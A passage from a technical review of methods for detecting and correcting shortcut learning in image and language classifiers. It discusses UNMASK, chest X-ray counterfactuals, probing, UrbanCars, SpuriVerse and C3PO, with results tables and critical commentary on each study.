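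Last-layer retraining worked best on CivilComments. With groups from UNMASK, it gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, which Ravuru and Srivastava say matches the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with hand-labeled groups. Ravuru and Srivastava took the 70.1% from the earlier paper and did not rerun the experiment. Ordinary training scored 55.6% in that paper, so the hand-labeled groups produced a slightly larger gain, 14.5 points compared with 12.9 for UNMASK's groups.

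The closest thing to a control description is a comparison in which three other sets of cues went through the same retraining: the single words most strongly associated with each label, single words that had passed UNMASK's statistical tests, and a language model's suggestions that were not put through those tests. The table shows BERT's results in percent.

| Source of the cues | CivilComments, worst group | HANS |
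|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.0 | 52.4 |
| Single words | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| Single words, tested | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Language model, untested | 65.1 | 60.5 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 | 63.8 |

The HANS column uses plain product of experts, so UNMASK's score is slightly lower than the 65.0% above. On both datasets, tested single words produced about 70% of the gain, and UNMASK's cues added 3 to 4 points. On HANS, this addition is smaller than the variation between UNMASK's runs, and the comparison methods had only one run each.

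These rival cues have some relevance, so the comparison measures how much better descriptions help, not how much it helps to have a relevant description at all. The untested single words on CivilComments come closest to a true control. All ten were insults and none named a demographic group, yet they produced 5.8 of the 12.9 points, with large variation between runs.

The ranking also changed with the training method. With product of experts on CivilComments, using the untested single words gave 69.3% worst-group accuracy and UNMASK gave 66.0%. For all eight demographic groups, UNMASK's model did better on harmless comments and worse on toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as UNMASK removing more of the link between identity and toxicity. The worst group consisted of toxic comments, so worst-group accuracy fell, possibly because the correction acted more strongly on the cue.

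They also repeated the edits on some of the corrected BERT models. The average drop in probability was 62% smaller after last-layer retraining and 52% smaller after product of experts, so reliance decreased but did not disappear. This measurement appears to use the MNLI cues, where last-layer retraining lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. So the method that reduced measured reliance most also made the classifier much worse. One possible reason is that a less confident classifier has less probability to lose when someone removes a cue.

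### Auditing X-ray classifiers with a second generator

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) compare a shortcut-specific correction with more general ones. The classifiers detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The shortcut is the view, meaning whether the X-rays pass through the patient from back to front (PA) or front to back (AP). Patients too ill to stand usually have AP images. The dataset labels each image with its view, so the researchers use that label to specify the shortcut instead of describing it in a sentence.

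Xing and colleagues built ten training sets with increasingly strong correlations between view (PA or AP) and effusion. In the most extreme one, 81% of PA images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of AP images. Their image generator, RadCF, produced a version of each test image in the other view, and they counted how often the classifier changed its answer. This rate rose from 11% for the weakest correlation to 47% for the strongest. As a control, they flipped the original images, shifted them slightly or changed their colors, and the rate of changed answers stayed flat across the training sets. The increase was therefore not due to greater sensitivity to image changes in general.

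They also compared three corrections, each with the same number of training images. The first duplicated rare combinations of view and diagnosis, the second used ordinary augmentation such as cropping and rotation, and the third added images with the view changed. The table shows the results for the strongest correlation. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random image with effusion a higher score than a random image without it.

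| Training | AUC | AUC gap between views | Answers that change with the view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.703 | 0.084 | 59.3 |
| Duplicated rare combinations | 0.734 | 0.030 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.714 | 0.036 | 65.5 |
| Images with the view changed | 0.712 | 0.071 | 11.5 |

Duplicating rare combinations gave the highest AUC and the smallest gap between views, but nearly half of that classifier's answers still changed with the view. A comparison based on accuracy across groups would therefore favor this method despite the classifier's dependence on the view. Adding images in which the view had been changed greatly reduced that dependence and hardly affected AUC. Ordinary augmentation did not reduce the dependence, so extra variety in the images cannot explain the reduction.

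A classifier trained on generated images might learn to agree with one generator's edits without becoming robust to real changes of view. In their appendix, Xing and colleagues say they guarded against this by using one version of RadCF to make training images and another for the audit. In the main text, however, they name the audit version as the source of the training images too. If the main text is right, the safeguard was missing. Even if the appendix is right, both versions adapt a pretrained generator, apparently the same one, and could share some errors.

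The rate of changed answers also depends on factors other than the shortcut. In the training set with the weakest correlation, the rate was 7.0% with no correction but 21.4% after duplicating rare combinations. An answer changes when the probability crosses 50%, so a correction that moves more probabilities close to 50% can raise the rate without increasing reliance on the view. View and effusion are also still somewhat correlated in that training set, where 17.9% of PA images show effusion, compared with 9.9% of AP images.

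RadCF may also alter signs of disease when it changes the view. A separate classifier agreed with the original diagnosis in only 73% of the edited images, though some of the disagreements must be that classifier's own errors. If an edit removes the fluid, a changed answer is correct. The flipped and shifted images do not control for this because RadCF did not make them. A better control would use images that RadCF regenerated without changing the view. RadCF's errors affect all four classifiers, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single rate.

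### Encoded or used

Another way to look for a shortcut is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal features whether the cue is present. If the probe succeeds, the features encode the cue, but the model may not use it.

Suppose a network reduces each photograph to two numbers, $b$ for the evidence that the bird is a waterbird and $w$ for the background, which is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. Before correction, the score for "waterbird" is $2b + 3w$, so replacing water with land lowers it by 6. After correction, the score is $2b$, and replacing the background has no effect. A probe on $w$ identifies the background perfectly both before and after correction.

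The same is true of last-layer retraining. It leaves the features unchanged, so a probe on them must give the same result before and after, however much the model's reliance on the shortcut has changed.

Other methods also change the features, and for those the probe can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used a linear probe to predict whether all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. They applied it to versions of BERT trained on MNLI with and without corrections for shortcuts. The corrections included product of experts and debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that a weak model already gets right.

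They used compression to measure how easily the probe could extract the cue. Compression is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without the features, divided by the number needed with them. A higher value means the cue is easier to extract. The table's last column gives accuracy on HANS pairs where every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first does not imply the second.

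| Version of BERT | Probe accuracy (%) | Compression | HANS, rule fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on MNLI | 77.4 | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 88.8 | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts | 91.7 | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | 93.6 | 4.8 | 75.3 |

A probe detected word overlap most clearly in the models that followed the shared-word rule least, possibly because a model has to detect overlap to discount it. Someone who judged these corrections by the probe alone would conclude that they had increased reliance on the shortcut.

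A failed probe is not conclusive either, because a linear probe can miss information that the features encode nonlinearly. Testing whether a model uses a cue requires changing the cue and seeing whether the prediction changes.

Removing a cue from a model's features is also a stricter goal than stopping the model from using it, and it can lower accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried LEACE, which projects the cue directions out of the features, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points. Some loss is expected, because the model has to compare the words of two sentences to judge whether one implies the other, and the projection removes some of the information it needs to do that.

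## How far a correction reaches beyond the described failure

A correction may stop a bird classifier from using water in one test set, but people will also use the classifier on other pictures, including some with misleading cues that nobody has described. Whether the correction helps on those pictures depends on what it changed in the model. The table orders the cases by how far they are from the description "the model relies on the water".

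| Distance | Example | What the correction must have changed |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same cue | A new picture of a gull on a lawn | The model gives water less weight in general and has not just memorized the corrected pictures |
| The same cue in another dataset | Birds beside ponds, taken by wildlife cameras | The model detects water through the same internal features in both datasets, and these have less weight |
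| A related cue | Reeds or a boat beside the bird | Both cues affect the prediction through a shared feature |
| An unrelated cue | A photographer's watermark | The evidence from the bird itself has become stronger, or the model has learned to judge whether a cue is relevant |

Most experiments test on new examples of the same cue from the same source, as in Waterbirds. A broader test is to train on MNLI and evaluate on HANS, a different dataset, and some of UNMASK's corrections still helped there. A corrected model can also shift to a related cue, as when Enouen and Galhotra's models came to rely on "bamboo" instead of "forest".

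### Correcting one of two shortcuts

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying this problem in which a model must tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background and the object beside the car each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so neither matches in only 0.25% of the pictures.

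They corrected models using labels for one shortcut or both, and reported how far accuracy fell below the average when a cue was misleading. The table converts these gaps into percent accuracy. "Equal groups" means training on a subset with the same number of pictures in each group.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
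| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Equal groups, background labels | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Equal groups, object labels | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

Every method given labels for only one of the two shortcuts did worse than ordinary training when the other was misleading. Li and colleagues conclude that correcting one shortcut amplifies reliance on the other.

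The results only partly support this. With equal groups and background labels, accuracy with a misleading object was about 56% whatever the background, so the model no longer used the background much. Before the correction, a misleading object lowered accuracy by about 13 points on a typical background and by 54 points on a misleading one. Afterwards, the drops were about 38 and 37 points, respectively. The drop grew on typical backgrounds because they had been compensating for the misleading object, and the correction removed that help.

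With equal groups and object labels, the background's effect grew in both cases, from about 17 to 63 points in one and from 58 to 65 in the other. Some corrections may therefore also increase reliance on the other cue.

### Why some groups get worse

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the loss of help with a linear model in which the cues are independent once the label is known. If a cue matches the label with probability $\rho$, it contributes $s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ to the score, with a plus sign when it points to the right label and a minus sign when it does not. For an example whose real evidence is intact, the score for the right label is

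$$M = s_c + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{misleading}} s_j$$

Here $s_c$ is the contribution of the real evidence, such as the car's shape, and the sums cover only uncorrected shortcuts. The prediction is right if $M$ is positive.

In UrbanCars, each shortcut would contribute $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. If the car's shape indicates the right answer 90% of the time, then $s_c = 2.20$.

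| Picture | Before | After correcting the background |
|---|---|---|
| Only the object is misleading | $2.20 + 2.94 - 2.94 = 2.20$ | $2.20 - 2.94 = -0.74$ |
| Both are misleading | $2.20 - 2.94 - 2.94 = -3.68$ | $2.20 - 2.94 = -0.74$ |

The model starts to misclassify cars for which only the object is misleading, although the object's weight stays at 2.94. The lowest score rises from −3.68 to −0.74. In this model, correcting another shortcut cannot lower worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in other groups, and an evaluation that reports only worst-group accuracy will not show that drop.

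Alavi tested whether a correction spreads to other cues by adding eight artificial shortcuts, such as a colored tint and a border, to pictures of cats and dogs. After the model was trained on exact edits that broke the correlation for four of them, its accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where the only misleading shortcuts were among the other four. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such pictures and rose in none.

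The harm was much smaller for bird images with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Correcting the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. The bird network was pretrained on ImageNet and could recognize the birds well, while the cat and dog network had no pretraining and could reach only about 73% from the animal alone. Under the formula, every group is classified correctly once $s_c$ exceeds the sum of the remaining shortcuts. Training a model to recognize the object itself better could therefore help against cues that nobody has named.

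Correcting only one shortcut leaves the model vulnerable to bad edits. Alavi replaced the bird in 5% of the edited training pictures with a bird of the other kind and kept the old label. These pictures make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, so the watermark, the uncorrected shortcut, can outweigh it. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### The watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a natural case of several shortcuts in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The added watermark had different text from those in the training data, so the network responds to the presence of a watermark rather than to particular words, and a correction tied to one text would be too narrow.

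Refitting the networks' last layer on pictures with randomly added watermarks reduced the accuracy drop caused by a watermark, the named cue, from 25.4 to 5.8 points. But the drop from changing the background hardly changed, going from 5.2 to 5.3 points, and the networks relied on texture about as much as before.

They count several small changes like this as further cases of amplification. After they trained on pictures with altered textures, adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30 points before that training. There are only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the 6-point difference is three pictures. The ImageNet results are good evidence that corrections do not spread, but much weaker evidence that corrections do harm.

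Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each type of altered picture, plus a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, its accuracy when both cues were misleading was 5.9 points below average, compared with 69.2 points below for ordinary training. The method requires someone to name every shortcut beforehand.

### Training on many shortcuts

A model might learn something more general if it trains on many different shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested this with vision-language models, starting from GPT-4o's 11,225 errors on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue, and human annotators accepted 194 of those attributions. For example, a person holding an umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining although the sun is out.

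To check each cue, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate ten pictures with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases where the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. This confirms most of the cues, but some cases could have passed by chance. A model with a 50% chance of getting each picture right would get at least three fewer right in the set with the cue about 13% of the time. A few categories, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, also look more like ordinary perceptual errors than shortcuts.

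None of the 15 models tested, the newest from 2025, scored above 37.9% on the original photographs, where random guessing gives 40.7%. The scores are low partly because the set includes only photographs that GPT-4o had got wrong.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them. On the original photographs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, Llama-3.2-11B's from 35.5% to 50.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Some of GPT-4o's gain would probably occur with any new prompt, since asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 25.0%. The researchers conclude that prompting is not a general solution, but their prompt lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 2 points, much less than fine-tuning did.

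For fine-tuning, the 124 cues were split so that no test cue appeared in training. The table shows percent accuracy on the original photographs with unseen misleading cues and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, misleading cues | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, misleading cues | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
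| Photographs with misleading cues | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on generated images nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on unseen cues and more than doubled Qwen's.

#### A general habit or a trick for the test

Familiarity with the question format explains little of this gain. The ordinary questions come from the same benchmarks, and there are about as many of them as generated images, but training on them raised Llama's accuracy by only 7 points and did not help Qwen. The style of the generated images cannot explain the gain either, because the test images are real photographs.

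A more serious possibility is that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer, because in every training picture with a misleading cue, the answer the cue suggests is wrong. A model that did this would do better on the test and worse on ordinary questions, where both models did lose 14 to 17 points. The researchers instead interpret this loss as a sign that models need shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions.

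Llama must have become better at telling when the obvious answer is wrong, because reversing every answer could not have produced its scores. It started with 41.6% correct, so reversal could have given at most 58.4%, and only if every question had two options. Llama reached 80.0%. Reversal would also have lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions to 26.6% or less, but it scored 56.8%.

Both models gained 29.6 points on unseen cues after training on generated images and ordinary questions together, even though the obvious answer is usually right in the ordinary half. They also lost 7 to 9 points on ordinary questions. This suggests that they learned something general about misleading cues but also came to reject obvious answers somewhat too often.

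The generated pictures without the cue would be a better test. A model that has learned to ignore umbrellas should still answer "sunny" when nobody is holding one, while a model that now counts umbrellas as evidence against rain might not. The main results do not include accuracy on these pictures after fine-tuning.

The unseen cues are also partly familiar, because most of the 124 cues fall into a few broad categories, such as objects that often appear together, and the random split puts the same categories in training and testing. Holding out a whole category would show whether the learned behavior extends to unrelated cues. Each test also has only about 25 original photographs, so one answer changes the score by about 4 points.

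### Corrections applied where they do not belong

The losses on ordinary questions suggest that a correction can also reach too far. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied this problem in language models that learn from a sentence of feedback. In one of their examples, the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet. The model should not apply this feedback to a question about good C++ libraries or the Haitian revolution.

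Their method, C3PO, turns the sentence into three sets of training prompts. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies (in scope) and prompts that look similar but are outside its scope (near scope). Unrelated prompts (out of scope) come from an existing dataset. The model being corrected answers all of them, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Fine-tuning minimizes

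$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}$ falls as the revised answers become more probable relative to the original ones. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ is the negative log-probability of the model's original answers, so it falls when the model continues to give them.

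Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B. The middle column of the table shows how much better the new answers follow the feedback where it applies, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column is the average size of the change where the feedback does not apply, so lower is better.

| Method | Follows feedback in scope | Changes outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
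| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers, with unaffected prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training without the "keep" losses | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt produced the highest compliance but also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. Compared with prompting, C3PO reduced these unwanted changes by 70% (the abstract gives 30%) and compliance by about a sixth. Its remaining score of 0.15 for unwanted changes may not all be overgeneralization. The score uses absolute differences between pairs of answers, so two samples from the unchanged model would probably not score zero either.

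The method is a useful pattern for correcting shortcuts in models that do more than one task, although Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023 and newer ones are better at following simple conditions in a prompt. If the description is "ignore the lake", the near-scope set would contain questions where the lake matters, such as whether there is somewhere to swim. The mixed training data in SpuriVerse has a similar role, but its ordinary questions were not chosen to resemble the misleading ones.

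Stephan and colleagues also combined two pieces of feedback by adding the LoRA adapters they had trained for each. On average across ten pairs, compliance hardly fell and unwanted changes did not increase. But the average could hide conflicts like those Khani and Ribeiro found between related concepts.

### Associations that nobody described

All these corrections start from a failure somebody has noticed. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for unexpected associations in image search with models like CLIP. It needs no labels or errors, which image search often lacks because a query such as "good person" has no single right answer.

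SPELUNKA captions every image in a collection and uses a language model to extract objects and descriptions from the captions. It then compares how often each appears in the top search results and in the whole collection. On a set of portraits, the image model AIMv2 ranked smiling people higher than others for the query "good".

The captions may be wrong, but Parent and colleagues prove that this need not change the direction of the result. If the captioner mentions a smile in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that have one and a share $\beta$ of those that do not, the expected difference is

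$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points appears as 10.

The proof assumes that the captioner's error rates are the same for the top results as for all other images. Suppose 40% of the people in each set smile, but $\alpha$ is 0.8 for the top results and 0.6 for the collection. The captions would then mention smiles in 38% of the top results and 30% of the collection, and SPELUNKA would find an association that does not exist. Such errors are plausible when the captioner and the search model share a bias. For example, the captioner in Bias-to-Text probably mistook landbirds on beaches for gulls.

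Parent and colleagues also repeated the search for "person" on a second set of portraits. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both sets, though their strength often differed. In AIMv2, smiling people were overrepresented by 12.3 points in one set and 6.0 in the other. The associations therefore seem to belong to the models and not just to one dataset, which is necessary for a correction based on one dataset to work on another.

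The paper shows only one correction, which projects the smiling direction out of the embeddings. The share of smiling people in the results for "good" then matched their share in the collection. The paper does not report whether this also worked on the second set or for a related query such as "kind person".

A person still has to judge each association before it can serve as a failure description, because SPELUNKA measures frequencies and cannot determine whether an association is harmful or relevant to the query.

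### Adding a method that needs no description

One could correct the described shortcut first and then use a general method for the rest. Results on UrbanCars suggest this could work. Just Train Twice upweights the mistakes of a briefly trained model, so it corrects whichever shortcut that model uses most. After one pass over the data, the UrbanCars network mainly followed the background, and Just Train Twice reduced the accuracy gap for misleading backgrounds from 15.3 to 8.1 points but increased the gap for objects from 11.2 to 13.3. Starting from a network trained for two passes had the opposite effect, with gaps of 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects. Correcting the background first should make the remaining mistakes reflect reliance on the object more clearly.

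Alavi observed something like this in a system that proposes shortcuts from a model's mistakes. In one run on the bird images with watermarks, the system found the watermark only after correcting for the background. It then used the model's mistakes to produce a second description, of the watermark, and corrected for it with a matching edit.

Methods that use no descriptions can help considerably, but not reliably. In Alavi's comparison, ShortcutProbe, which uses neither descriptions nor group labels, raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 88.5%. With exact edits for both shortcuts, accuracy reached 94.1%. ShortcutProbe did not help on either version of Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures with misleading backgrounds. No method can always identify shortcuts from the training data alone, because two causal explanations can fit the same data but imply that different features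 will remain reliable.

Direct evidence on combining methods is limited to the shortcut that the test set already measures. Just Train Twice improved somewhat when combined with either ASPIRE's generated images or SupER's attention guidance, but these experiments do not show whether combining methods also helps with a second, undescribed shortcut. One could test this on UrbanCars by describing only the background, training with the correction alone, with Just Train Twice alone and with both, and comparing accuracy on cars with a misleading object.

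Another option is to correct many cues without choosing among them. Alavi used 12 types of rewrite for MNLI. Training on all of them gave 64.7% accuracy on HANS, compared with 62.8% for rewrites selected from the model's mistakes and 59.0% for ordinary training. If more rewrites are easy to produce, covering enough shortcuts may matter more than identifying the right one.
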